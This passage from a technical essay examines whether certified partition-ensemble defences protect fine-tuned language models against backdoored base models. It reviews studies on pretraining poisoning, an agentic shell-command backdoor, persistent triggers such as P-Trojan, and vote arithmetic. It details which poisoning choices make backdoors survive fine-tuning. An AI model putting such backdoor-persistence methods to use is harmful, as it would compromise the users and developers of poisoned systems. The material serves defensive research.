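The second step of the proof requires the same B on both sides, which holds if changing D cannot change B. If it can, the voters $A(B(D), P_i)$ and $A(B(D'), P_i)$ may differ even though nobody has touched $P_i$, so one changed example could change all 50 voters. This is worse for the certificate than a backdoor in a fixed B, which leaves the theorem true. When B varies with D, the theorem's premise fails, and the radius of 18 no longer bounds even the effect of changes to the fine-tuning data.

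The premise can fail when the fine-tuning dataset was also in the pretraining corpus, which is quite possible if the dataset is public and the corpus comes from the web. Whether it fails depends on when the attacker acts. If he alters the developer's copy of the dataset after the base model's release, B is already fixed and the proof holds, even if the corpus contained the original version. But if he alters the public source before the pretraining crawl and the developer's download, the same edit affects both B and one of the parts.

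Ghitu and Wicker's two main experiments differ in whether the base model could have been pretrained on the fine-tuning data. The tool-calling examples came from Toucan, a dataset that appeared in late 2025, after the OLMo-2 model they fine-tuned, so the examples can't have been in its pretraining data. The preference data was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which dates from 2022, and the three models they fine-tuned on it date from 2024, so their pretraining corpora could have included copies. Ghitu and Wicker aim these certificates at an attacker who targets the alignment phase, after pretraining, so the premise that the attacker hasn't influenced the base model holds. It would not hold for someone who had tampered with the public dataset in 2022.

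Any quantity that a developer computes from the whole dataset and passes to every voter causes the same problem. Levine and Feizi found an example in the code on which they based their MNIST experiments. It rescaled images using constants computed from the entire training set, even when training a model on only a small part of that set. Adding one image would have changed the constants and therefore every voter. Levine and Feizi computed the constants within each part instead, and described the original as a minor error. The error probably had little effect on accuracy, but the theorem would not have applied.

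Tuning is a subtler case. Developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, by trying several values and keeping the best. Liu and colleagues searched over five learning rates, 100 training lengths and seven sample sizes, and judged the results on separate validation images. Using separate images keeps the search from inflating the final test score, but the settings still depend on D because all the classifiers they compared had learned from D. In principle, one poisoned example could change which learning rate is chosen, and every voter would then train at the new rate. Ghitu and Wicker also optimised the learning rate and two other settings for each of their three models.

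The vote-counting proof doesn't cover this attack, and a certificate is supposed to hold against the worst case. An attacker would struggle to gain much this way, though, because a few bad examples among thousands will rarely change which setting comes out best.

The simplest remedy is to fix the settings before looking at D, or to choose them on a different dataset. A developer who wants to tune on D can instead check every combination that the search might select. If the ensemble gives the same answer under all of them, with a radius of at least k each time, it doesn't matter which combination the poisoned data would have led to. This check takes a lot of computation. For a search as large as Liu and colleagues', it means training 35 ensembles of 1,000 voters and taking a vote at each of the 100 training lengths. Developers also commonly pick the base model from a shortlist by comparing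 the candidates' performance on D, which makes B depend on D. The same check works there.

B can also change for reasons unrelated to D. In their text experiments, Wang and colleagues obtained representations of newsgroup posts from models that Google and OpenAI run on their own servers. A developer who does this never has the weights, and the provider can replace them. Any radius she has computed holds only for the version she used.

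### Shared images and certified labels

Levine and Feizi's variant for changed labels, Semi-Supervised Deep Partition Aggregation, is a useful precedent because both its formula and its theorem account for the shared component. It defines each voter as a function of all the training images without their labels, the voter's own part of the data with labels, and the input to classify. The unlabeled images are common to all voters, as B is in an ensemble of language models. The theorem covers only datasets that differ from the original in their labels, and the proof relies on the two datasets containing the same images, so poisoning within this threat model cannot change the shared component.

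Levine and Feizi learned these features on MNIST with RotNet, which trains a network to predict how far an image has been rotated. On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, they used SimCLR, which trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. They learned the features once per dataset and reused them for every voter, which saved a great deal of training.

They also relied on the fixed images when splitting the data. They sorted all the images and dealt them out in order, which gives parts of equal size, instead of hashing each example. This would break the certificate if an attacker could insert an image, but it is safe when only labels can change. With 3,000 voters on MNIST, the median radius was 645 changed labels with sorting and 606 with hashing.

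As on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the traffic signs was much higher with the restricted claim. An ensemble of 100 voters trained from scratch reached 55.9% accuracy, with a median radius of 4 insertions or deletions. With shared features, 100 voters reached 96.8%, with a median radius of 50 changed labels, the maximum for that number of voters. A comparable claim for an ensemble of language models would be that k changes to the fine-tuning data cannot change the answer, given a base model with exactly these weights. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights with the radius so that anyone could check which model the claim covers.

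Mohgaonkar and colleagues still use the same premise in 2026. They describe the unlabelled data as "trustworthy" and certify only against changed labels. The data is trustworthy by definition if the attacker can change only labels, but if he can also add images, its trustworthiness is an assumption that may be wrong. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) presents an attack on the unlabelled data used in contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes SimCLR. The attack affects classifiers later built on the resulting features. The paper also tests bagging over the pretraining data as a defence, which gives a provable bound on the number of poisoned pretraining inputs but makes the classifiers substantially less accurate.

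## Whether a backdoor in the base model survives fine-tuning

The 47 to 3 vote for the attacker's answer was based on the assumption that almost every voter keeps its base model's backdoor. But a voter could lose it, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the developer's clean examples do not require the hidden behaviour. Several groups have tested this on single models by planting a backdoor, fine-tuning the model on clean data and counting how often the trigger still works.

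Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends partly on how the attacker planted it. An attacker who poisons the pretraining data controls only a small share of the documents and can't check whether they had any effect until the provider releases the model. An attacker who tampers with the weights has the model, so he can keep training until the backdoor works and test whether it survives fine-tuning before he publishes. A backdoor planted by tampering should therefore be harder to remove, and a result for one method is weak evidence about the other.

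### Poisoned documents in the pretraining corpus

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran what they describe as the first test of whether poisoned pretraining data can compromise a finished chatbot. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean example conversations and preference pairs, as a provider would. The poisoned documents imitated chats but used different formats from the one the models later learned, because an outside attacker would not know that format.

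"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tests four attacks, three of which are backdoors activated by a trigger. Denial of service makes the model produce gibberish, context extraction makes it repeat its prompt, which may contain confidential instructions, and jailbreaking makes it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack, belief manipulation, is not a backdoor because it has no trigger and biases the model towards a product or a false fact for every user.

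All the attacks except the jailbreak persisted through fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the fine-tuned model differs measurably from one without poison, so even a small effect counts. The denial-of-service attack had a large effect, making models reply with gibberish to as many as 100% of triggered prompts. A reply counted as gibberish if a second language model rated it as highly improbable text. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The attack still persisted when only 0.001% of tokens were poisoned.

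The jailbreak may have failed because providers fine-tune chatbots on examples of safe replies to harmful requests, the opposite of what the backdoor trains the model to do. But the triggered replies were often incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual pretraining for their design, may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly. If so, a more capable model might keep the jailbreak after fine-tuning.

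In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed about the same as the corpus grew. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, gave the larger models proportionally more text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish when it saw a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. In the largest model's corpus, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the tokens.

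Souly and colleagues did not fine-tune these 72 models. At the end of pretraining, they measured how much less probable the generated text became after the trigger, and they say they did not assess whether such backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning. They measured the effect of further clean training in a separate experiment with Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, until it did so on nearly every triggered prompt. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size.

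The share of triggered prompts that produced German fell slowly during this clean training. The rate of decline depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poisoned documents into the earlier training. They compared three mixtures, and the backdoor's success rate started near 100% in all of them, so the success rate when a backdoor is planted is a poor guide to how long it will last. They don't try to explain the differences from only three cases.

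### A backdoor that appears when the model learns to chat

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through every stage of training. They trained three Qwen3-architecture models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that answers requests with shell commands for a computer to run.

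The clean training had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 example conversations. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of replies. Reinforcement learning used 200 tasks whose results a program could check. Hu and colleagues repeated the whole process with three random seeds for each configuration.

The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can occur in a user's own request without any action by the attacker. Hu and colleagues call this an ordinary-string trigger, and it worked as well on paths absent from the poisoned documents as on paths that appeared in them.

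They also compared poisoned documents that imitated chats, as in the earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, with documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. The prose documents worked far better. With the ordinary-string trigger and the largest model, the final success rate was 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for imitation chats.

Hu and colleagues drew 32 replies to each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one reply contained the command. The table gives the success rates for prose documents, averaged over the three seeds. The last column shows the share of all individual replies that contained the command.

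| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Final rate per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string, 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string, 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
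| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor behaviour was weak after pretraining and became much stronger during supervised fine-tuning on clean data. In the 4B model with the ordinary-string trigger, the rate per reply rose from 3.8% to 48.7%. Hu and colleagues attribute this increase to the chat format. A pretrained model continues text and has not yet learned to treat a message as a request to answer. The same models scored about zero on ordinary shell tasks at that stage. The clean examples taught the models to answer requests with commands, and they then produced the planted command more often too.

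A developer who tried the trigger on the raw pretrained model would therefore probably have seen little effect. But the rates behind these averages varied widely between seeds. After pretraining, one of the three 4B runs had already reached 85% in any of 32 samples, while another was at 1.3%. Among the finished 1.7B models, the rate ranged from 24% to 84%.

Preference training left the rates almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning lowered most of them slightly. So the backdoor survived all the clean training, including more than 40,000 supervised examples that pair a plain-English request with the right shell command.

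Hu and colleagues defend the counting rule by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent that acts alone. But a voter in an ensemble normally gives one answer per question, so the rate per reply is the better starting point for working out its vote, which the next section does. For the 4B model, the rate per reply is 50.9% with the ordinary string and 1.8% with the rare one, compared with 92.7% and 10.5% under the counting rule.

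Two controls support the conclusion that the poison caused the behaviour. Models pretrained without poison never issued the command, with or without a trigger. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models never issued it on a standard set of 300 shell requests without a trigger, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of replies to the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed.

The poison also did not make the models noticeably less capable. After pretraining, the 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks with poison and 58.3% without. After all the fine-tuning, the poisoned 4B models chose the right first word of a shell command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and produced exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. As in the comparison between B and B\* in the previous section, the developer would not detect the poison by testing on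 ordinary inputs.

The attack needed many more documents than the gibberish trigger did. Judging by the smaller runs, 0.1% of the corpus was about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also trained models with 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues, in five runs covering all three model sizes. After fine-tuning, none of these models' replies contained the command. The comparison is inexact because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged roughly 200 tokens, while those for the gibberish trigger averaged 1,680. Still, it shows that the near-constant figure of 250 can't be carried over to a different behaviour measured after fine-tuning.

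With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the 4B model, again counting a prompt if the trigger worked in any of 32 samples. Without the trigger, the backdoor behavior never appeared on the same tasks. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.6% in the 0.6B model, 20.8% in the 1.7B model and 0.8% in the 4B model. Each figure comes from a single run and the corpora differed in size, so the higher rate in the 1.7B model may be mostly chance.

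In the main experiment, the final success rate with prose documents rose with model size for both triggers. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the experiment can't show whether even larger models would be more vulnerable. Small models are the relevant ones for partition ensembles, though, because a developer who has to run 500 voters for each answer will want small voters. Ghitu and Wicker's had about 1 billion parameters.

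### Tampered weights and repeated fine-tuning

An attacker who publishes a tampered model doesn't know what its users will do with it, and they may fine-tune it several times for different tasks. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested how well backdoors survive repeated fine-tuning in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker targets a task in which the model labels sentences as positive or negative, and the backdoor makes it refuse to answer when the trigger is present.

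The user then fine-tunes the model in two rounds. The first uses clean examples of the same labelling task, which Cui and colleagues regard as the worst case for the attacker. The second uses programming and mathematics problems, plus some of the labelling examples so that the model does not forget that task. None of the data contains the trigger.

They compared four ways of planting the backdoor. BadNet, an older method, trains the model on poisoned examples with a fixed trigger made of rare tokens. BadNet-CE, a variant, adjusts the trigger so that the model learns the backdoor more easily. BadEdit changes the weights directly. P-Trojan, the new method, chooses a trigger for which training on the clean task tends to reinforce the backdoor. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that produced the refusal on release, after the first round and after the second.

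| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 46%, 0%, 0% | 87%, 4%, 2% |
| BadNet-CE | 100%, 4%, 17% | 100%, 77%, 29% |
| BadEdit | 53%, 54%, 52% | 49%, 53%, 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

BadNet's backdoors faded almost completely in these two models. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, BadNet still worked on 70% of triggered inputs after the first round. BadNet-CE worked perfectly on release in all three models but lost most of its effect by the end. BadEdit's backdoors did not fade, but they worked only about half the time. P-Trojan kept at least 99% of its effect in every model.

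An older backdoor's failure to survive is therefore not evidence that clean fine-tuning removes backdoors in general. Unlike BadNet's attacker, P-Trojan's attacker tried to make the backdoor last. A developer who downloads a model doesn't know which kind of attacker she may face.

P-Trojan did weaken in one case, when Cui and colleagues left the labelling examples out of the second round. Its success rate on the 1.5B model fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary labelling fell to 81%. Adding the examples back restored the backdoor to 100% and the accuracy to 88%. Freezing part of the model during the second round also preserved both. The backdoor was tied to the labelling skill, so steps that protected the skill also protected the backdoor.

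Partition ensembles often use conservative fine-tuning methods, such as Ghitu and Wicker's frozen layers and LoRA adapters. Neither choice was a defence against backdoors. Cui and colleagues' results suggest that freezing layers could help a backdoor survive, though they did not test LoRA.

Some tampered models also look clean until the user fine-tunes them. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) studies image encoders in which the attacker hides a backdoor that clean fine-tuning brings back. The effect depends on the fine-tuning data, and the attacker has to guess roughly what task the user has in mind. Earlier attacks of this kind mostly failed when the user's task differed substantially from the original one and the user retrained the whole model. These results are for images and don't establish how well the approach would work in a language model. The increase that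 Hu and colleagues saw during fine-tuning needed no hiding step, because their models had not yet learned to answer requests.

### How much clean data it takes

A voter in a partition ensemble gets far less clean data than the models in these studies. Each voter in Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling experiment had 100 examples. Hu and colleagues' supervised stage used about 144,000, which gives roughly 11,000 weight updates over five passes with a batch size of 64. With the same settings, a voter with 100 examples would get about 10 updates. Smaller batches would allow more updates, but they would all use the same 100 examples.

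Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data would leave a backdoor almost intact. The reinforcement-learning stage in Hu and colleagues' experiment is close in size to a voter's training, with 200 tasks that the model practised repeatedly. The 4B model, which had already learned the chat format, showed the backdoor on 91.3% of prompts with the ordinary-string trigger before this stage and 92.7% after it. With the rare-string trigger, the rate fell from 13.8% to 10.5%. The comparison is rough because voters usually receive supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

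In another experiment, however, further fine-tuning removed much of a backdoor's effect. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German after a trigger, then fine-tuned it again on clean examples in which a German question received an English answer. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and at least 100 brought its success rate below 30%. Similar training on 2,000 examples almost eliminated the German-switching backdoor in Pythia.

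These clean examples taught the model to avoid answering in German, which directly opposed the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues could choose them because they knew what the backdoor did, but a developer without that knowledge could do so only by luck. The GPT-3.5 backdoor was also planted during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues think it may have been stored in relatively few weights, which could have made it easier to remove than one planted during pretraining.

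Clean data that did not target the behaviour removed the backdoor much more slowly. In another test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests, then continued fine-tuning on harmless examples. The attack's success rate fell to near zero only after about 100,000 examples. Here too, they had planted the backdoor in fine-tuning.

The type of clean data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount. This fits the failed jailbreak in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the safety data taught the opposite behaviour. It also suggests that whether the backdoor survives in a voter would depend on the voter's task. If the attacker's command looks like the answers that the fine-tuning teaches, as in Hu and colleagues' shell agent, the clean examples may make the voter more likely to produce it. If the task never calls for anything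 similar, the examples might make the behaviour less likely or have no effect, and the experiments don't show which.

### More voters, less training for each

If clean training does weaken a backdoor, the developer faces a conflict. She gets a larger possible radius by splitting her data into more parts, but each voter then has fewer clean examples with which to unlearn whatever the base model contains. This is an inference from the arithmetic of the vote and from experiments on single models. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, the choices are:

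| Number of voters | Clean examples per voter | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 24 |
| 500 | 100 | 249 |

Suppose that a voter needs c clean examples to lose the backdoor. A dataset of N examples can supply at most N/c voters with that many, and the radius is always less than half the number of voters. So if every voter is to lose the backdoor, the radius k must satisfy

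$$k < \frac{N}{2c}.$$

With N = 50,000 and c = 100, the radius can be as large as 249. With c = 1,000, it can't exceed 24. If c were 100,000, as in the Llama experiment, the 50,000 examples would not be enough for even one voter. The true value of c is unknown and probably varies between backdoors. For P-Trojan, perhaps no realistic amount of clean data on the attacked task is enough.

The formula simplifies by treating c as a fixed number, since the developer can also train for longer or at a higher learning rate on the same examples. The learning rate strongly affects how much a model learns from a few examples. When Souly and colleagues planted the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 poisoned examples were enough for an 80% success rate at the highest learning rate they tried, while 90 were needed at the lowest. A higher rate might likewise let 100 clean examples remove more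 of a backdoor, but it could also make the voters less accurate and less likely to agree, which would reduce the radius.

The developer can avoid part of the conflict by fine-tuning the base model once on a separate, trusted set of clean examples before making the copies that she fine-tunes on the 50 parts. The theorem still applies as long as the extra examples don't depend on the dataset that she splits. Every voter then benefits from all of the extra training, which doesn't use up data that the vote needs. But a poisoned example in the extra set can affect every voter, and the certificate doesn't count it.

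Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling voters already shared a fine-tuning stage, because they started from OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues' clean training tested this kind of shared stage, and the backdoor survived. The training also taught the chat format that made the backdoor active. A voter that starts from an instruction-tuned model could therefore inherit an active backdoor, which its 100 examples would have to remove. The backdoor might not become active in a voter that starts from a raw pretrained model, since 100 examples may be too few to teach the model to answer requests reliably.

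Zhang, Souly, Hu, Cui, Jin and their colleagues fine-tuned models one at a time on the full clean dataset, so their results don't test the conflict directly. A direct test would start from one poisoned base model and one clean dataset, split the data into 5, 50 and 500 parts, and measure the voters' success rate per reply at each setting. It would need both a raw and an instruction-tuned version of the base model, because the two could give opposite results. If the rate rose as the parts got smaller, the developer would get a larger radius but less protection against the poisoned base model. If the rate fell because 100 examples were too few to elicit the backdoor behavior, the voters might also be too poorly trained to be useful, so the test would also have to report their accuracy on ordinary questions.

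## When a surviving backdoor wins the vote

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning may work only some of the time, so the developer needs to know how often it would win a vote among 50 voters. Let p be the probability that one voter gives the attacker's answer to a triggered question. The simplest calculation assumes that p is the same for every voter and question, that the voters answer independently, and that every voter that resists the trigger gives the same correct answer. The attacker then needs 26 votes to win.

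### The chance of 26 votes

Under these assumptions, the number of votes for the attacker follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 50 tosses of a biased coin. The chance that he wins is

$$\Pr(\text{attacker wins}) = \sum_{j=26}^{50}\binom{50}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{50-j}.$$

If p is 0.3, the attacker wins on 0.09% of triggered questions, or about one in 1,070. If p is 0.4, he wins on 5.7%, and if p is 0.6, on 90%. Replacing a single model with this ensemble therefore makes a backdoor with p = 0.3 about 320 times less effective, but makes one with p = 0.6 more effective.

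With more voters, the attacker's chance of winning changes more steeply as p passes 0.5. With 500 voters, the attacker needs 251 votes, and the probability of getting them is about 0.000003 if p is 0.4 and about 0.999996 if p is 0.6. But adding voters also makes each voter's part of the training data smaller, which may change p.

The threshold falls below one half if the voters that resist the trigger disagree. In the running example, the voters split 44 to 6 on a question without a trigger. If the resisting voters split in the same proportion, the attacker wins with 24 votes, because only about 23 of the other 26 voters give the correct answer. The attacker's chance of winning at p = 0.4 rises from 5.7% to about 16%.

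### What a success rate over 32 replies means for one vote

Published success rates are not always estimates of p. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-string trigger, but this is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 replies contained the attacker's command. If every reply independently contained the command with the same probability p, that share would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$. Setting this to 0.927 gives p = 0.079. With 50 independent voters at that rate, the attacker would win the vote on fewer than one in a quadrillion questions.

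That conclusion would be wrong, since Hu and colleagues measured a rate per reply of 50.9% for this model. The two figures are compatible because the backdoor worked more often on some prompts than on others. If a backdoor worked every time on half of the prompts and never on the other half, both the rate over 32 replies and the rate per reply would be 50%. The more the prompts differ in this way, the further the simple conversion falls below the true rate. The table compares the two for the finished models, averaged over three training runs. The last column divides the rate per reply by the share of prompts on which the command appeared at all.

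| Trigger and model size | Command in any of 32 replies | Rate per reply if all prompts were alike | Measured rate per reply | Measured rate on prompts where it ever appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Ordinary string, 1.7B | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% | 21% |
| Ordinary string, 4B | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% | 55% |
| Rare string, 4B | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 17% |

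A rate of 50.9% is almost at the threshold, where small differences matter most. Across the three 4B runs, which differed only in their random seed, the rate per reply ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%. If all prompts were alike, an attacker facing 50 independent voters would win on 2% of triggered questions at the lower rate and 94% at the higher one. The real range would be narrower, because the prompts do differ. Each of these runs included its own pretraining, whereas all the voters in an ensemble share one pretraining run, so adding voters can't average out the variation between pretraining runs.

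### Some questions are easier for the attacker

Software engineers studied voting among imperfect programs long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a voting program picks the majority output. The method was expected to be very reliable, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models the case in which errors coincide. Its central function, the intensity of coincident errors, describes how prone programmers are to make mistakes that cause separate versions to fail together.

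The same idea applies to triggered questions. Let θ(x) be the probability that a voter gives the attacker's answer to question x, and let p now be its average over all triggered questions. Suppose that on any one question the voters really are independent. Two voters then both give the attacker's answer with probability θ(x)², and averaging over the questions gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

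If two voters failed independently across all questions, they would both fail with probability p². Any variation in the failure rate between questions adds a positive variance term, so the voters fail together more often than that.

Variation in θ across questions can greatly change the outcome of the vote. If θ is 0.8 on a third of the triggered questions and 0.05 on the rest, its average is still 0.3, but the attacker wins almost every vote in the first group and almost none in the second. The attacker therefore wins on about 33% of the questions, compared with 0.09% if θ were 0.3 on all of them. Variation can also help the developer. If p is 0.6 because the backdoor always works on 60% of the questions and never on the others, the attacker wins on 60% of them, rather than the 90% expected if p were 0.6 on every question. In both cases the ensemble resists the backdoor about as well as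 a single voter would.

Hu and colleagues' rates show that real prompts vary in this way, but they aren't enough to predict how a vote would go. If 50 exact copies of the 4B model each drew a reply at random, the attacker would win on most prompts for which the model includes the command in more than half of its replies. The two published averages, 92.7% and 50.9%, are consistent with anywhere from 9% to 93% of prompts being of this kind. If the copies instead gave their single most likely reply, they would all agree, and the attacker would win only when that reply contained the command. Real voters are trained on different data, which should make their answers less alike, but experiments on single models can't show by how much.

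### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

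Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, while independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so about 126 times. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

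About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification required comparing the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

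At most eight of the 27 programs in the experiment failed on any input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson conclude only that an N-version system may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, and they limit the result to the problem they used. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

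The voters in a partition ensemble have much more in common than those students did. They start with the same weights, including any backdoor, and an attacker would design the backdoor to make them fail in the same way. I expect their failures to be more strongly dependent than those in the 1986 experiment, although the faults there were accidental rather than deliberate.

### Shared causes set a floor

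Reliability engineers often describe dependence with the beta-factor model, which splits each component's failures into a share β that affects all components at once and a remainder that affects each one separately. If p is 0.3 and β is 0.1, a shared cause makes all 50 voters give the attacker's answer on 3% of triggered questions. On the others, the voters act independently and the attacker almost never gets 26 votes. He wins on about 3.0% of triggered questions, 32 times as often as he would if the voters were fully independent.

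Extra voters can't reduce that figure below βp, which is 3% here. So very small probabilities calculated by assuming independence, such as three in a million for 500 voters, deserve little trust. Butler and Finelli make a similar argument about separately written software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at very high levels of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

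The beta-factor model is crude because a shared cause in it affects either every voter or none. Some limits on how often the attacker wins hold however the votes depend on one another. The 50 voters cast an average of 50p votes per question for the attacker, and he needs at least 26 to win, so he can win on at most 50p/26 of the questions. When he loses, he gets at most 25 votes, so he must win on at least 2p − 1 of the questions to average 50p. The table compares these limits with the two simplest cases.

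| Rate for one voter | 50 independent voters | 50 identical voters | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09% | 30% | 0% | 58% |
| 40% | 5.7% | 40% | 0% | 77% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% | 0% | 96% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 20% | 100% |

The attacker does best when his votes come in groups just large enough to win, rather than when all voters are identical. For a weak backdoor, the upper limit on his wins is still low. The rare-string trigger in the 4B model worked in 1.8% of replies, so if voters kept it at that rate, the attacker would win on at most 3.5% of triggered questions. This limit assumes that the resisting voters agree on an answer, which is safe to assume only for some tasks.

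### Fixed commands and random gibberish

Suppose a backdoor works in 45 of the 50 voters and the other 5 give the correct answer. If the backdoor makes all 45 produce the same command, the attacker wins by 45 votes to 5. If it makes them produce random gibberish, they will probably produce 45 different strings, and the correct answer then wins with 5 votes to 1 for each string.

The certificate for this answer is weak. The gap is 4, and $2k+1 \le 4$ allows k = 1, whereas the same ensemble reaches k = 18 on an ordinary question. An attacker who can also poison the fine-tuning data needs only two well-placed examples to force a tie. But a developer who withholds answers with a very small radius would notice that something was wrong. The fixed command would have a radius of 19, so she would get no such warning about it.

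Gibberish backdoors also took far fewer poisoned documents to plant than the shell command did, so on this evidence voting works best against the attack that needs the least poison. But this depends on how the voters choose tokens. If each voter outputs its most likely token, 45 voters with the same base model may all output the same "random" one, because they inherit the same slight preferences, and the gibberish would then win the vote. The same could happen if they sample with a shared random seed.

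Scattering can also work against the developer. If only 5 voters produce the attacker's command and the other 45 answer correctly, each in different words, an ensemble that compares whole replies will pick the command by 5 votes to 1. Ghitu and Wicker describe this problem for long phrases, where voters word a reply slightly differently and the votes spread out. In the extreme case, two identical commands are enough to win. A backdoor that works in 1.8% of replies would then win on 23% of triggered questions if the voters were independent, and the 3.5% limit would no longer apply.

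Correct voters largely avoid splitting their votes on tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as choosing one of 150 software tools, because they give identical answers. Voting on one token at a time also helps, since differently worded replies often begin the same way. But every voter must then continue from the tokens that have already won. If the opening of the attacker's command wins, voters that would never have started the command may complete it, especially if they all learned it as a fixed string in pretraining. If a harmless opening wins, voters with the backdoor may continue harmlessly. A single token could therefore decide whether the command wins, so the share of whole replies that contain the command is only a rough guide to the result.

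### An attack test with a clean base model

A vote can help against real attacks. In Ghitu and Wicker's backdoor test, an ensemble of 20 voters cut the highest attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. For Qwen1.5-4B, the highest rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. The backdoor made replies mention a chosen subject and came only from poisoned preference data.

Splitting the data did not keep the poison away from most voters, because with a tenth of the examples poisoned, about a tenth of each of the 20 parts would be poisoned too. The attack is also far larger than the certificate covers, so the improvement must have another cause.

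One possible cause is the vote itself. If each of the 20 voters independently mentioned the subject 48.9% of the time, at least 11 would do so on about 37% of prompts, far more than 5.7%. A rate of about 35% per voter would give a result close to 5.7%. This comparison is rough because the ensemble votes on tokens, while mentions can appear anywhere in a reply. It suggests that the voters mentioned the subject less often than the single model did, that their mentions fell in different places in their replies, or both.

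The voters may have been weaker than the single model because each had much less training in which to learn the backdoor. To keep total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each voter for 250. They don't report success rates for individual voters, so the test can't separate the effect of short training from that of voting.

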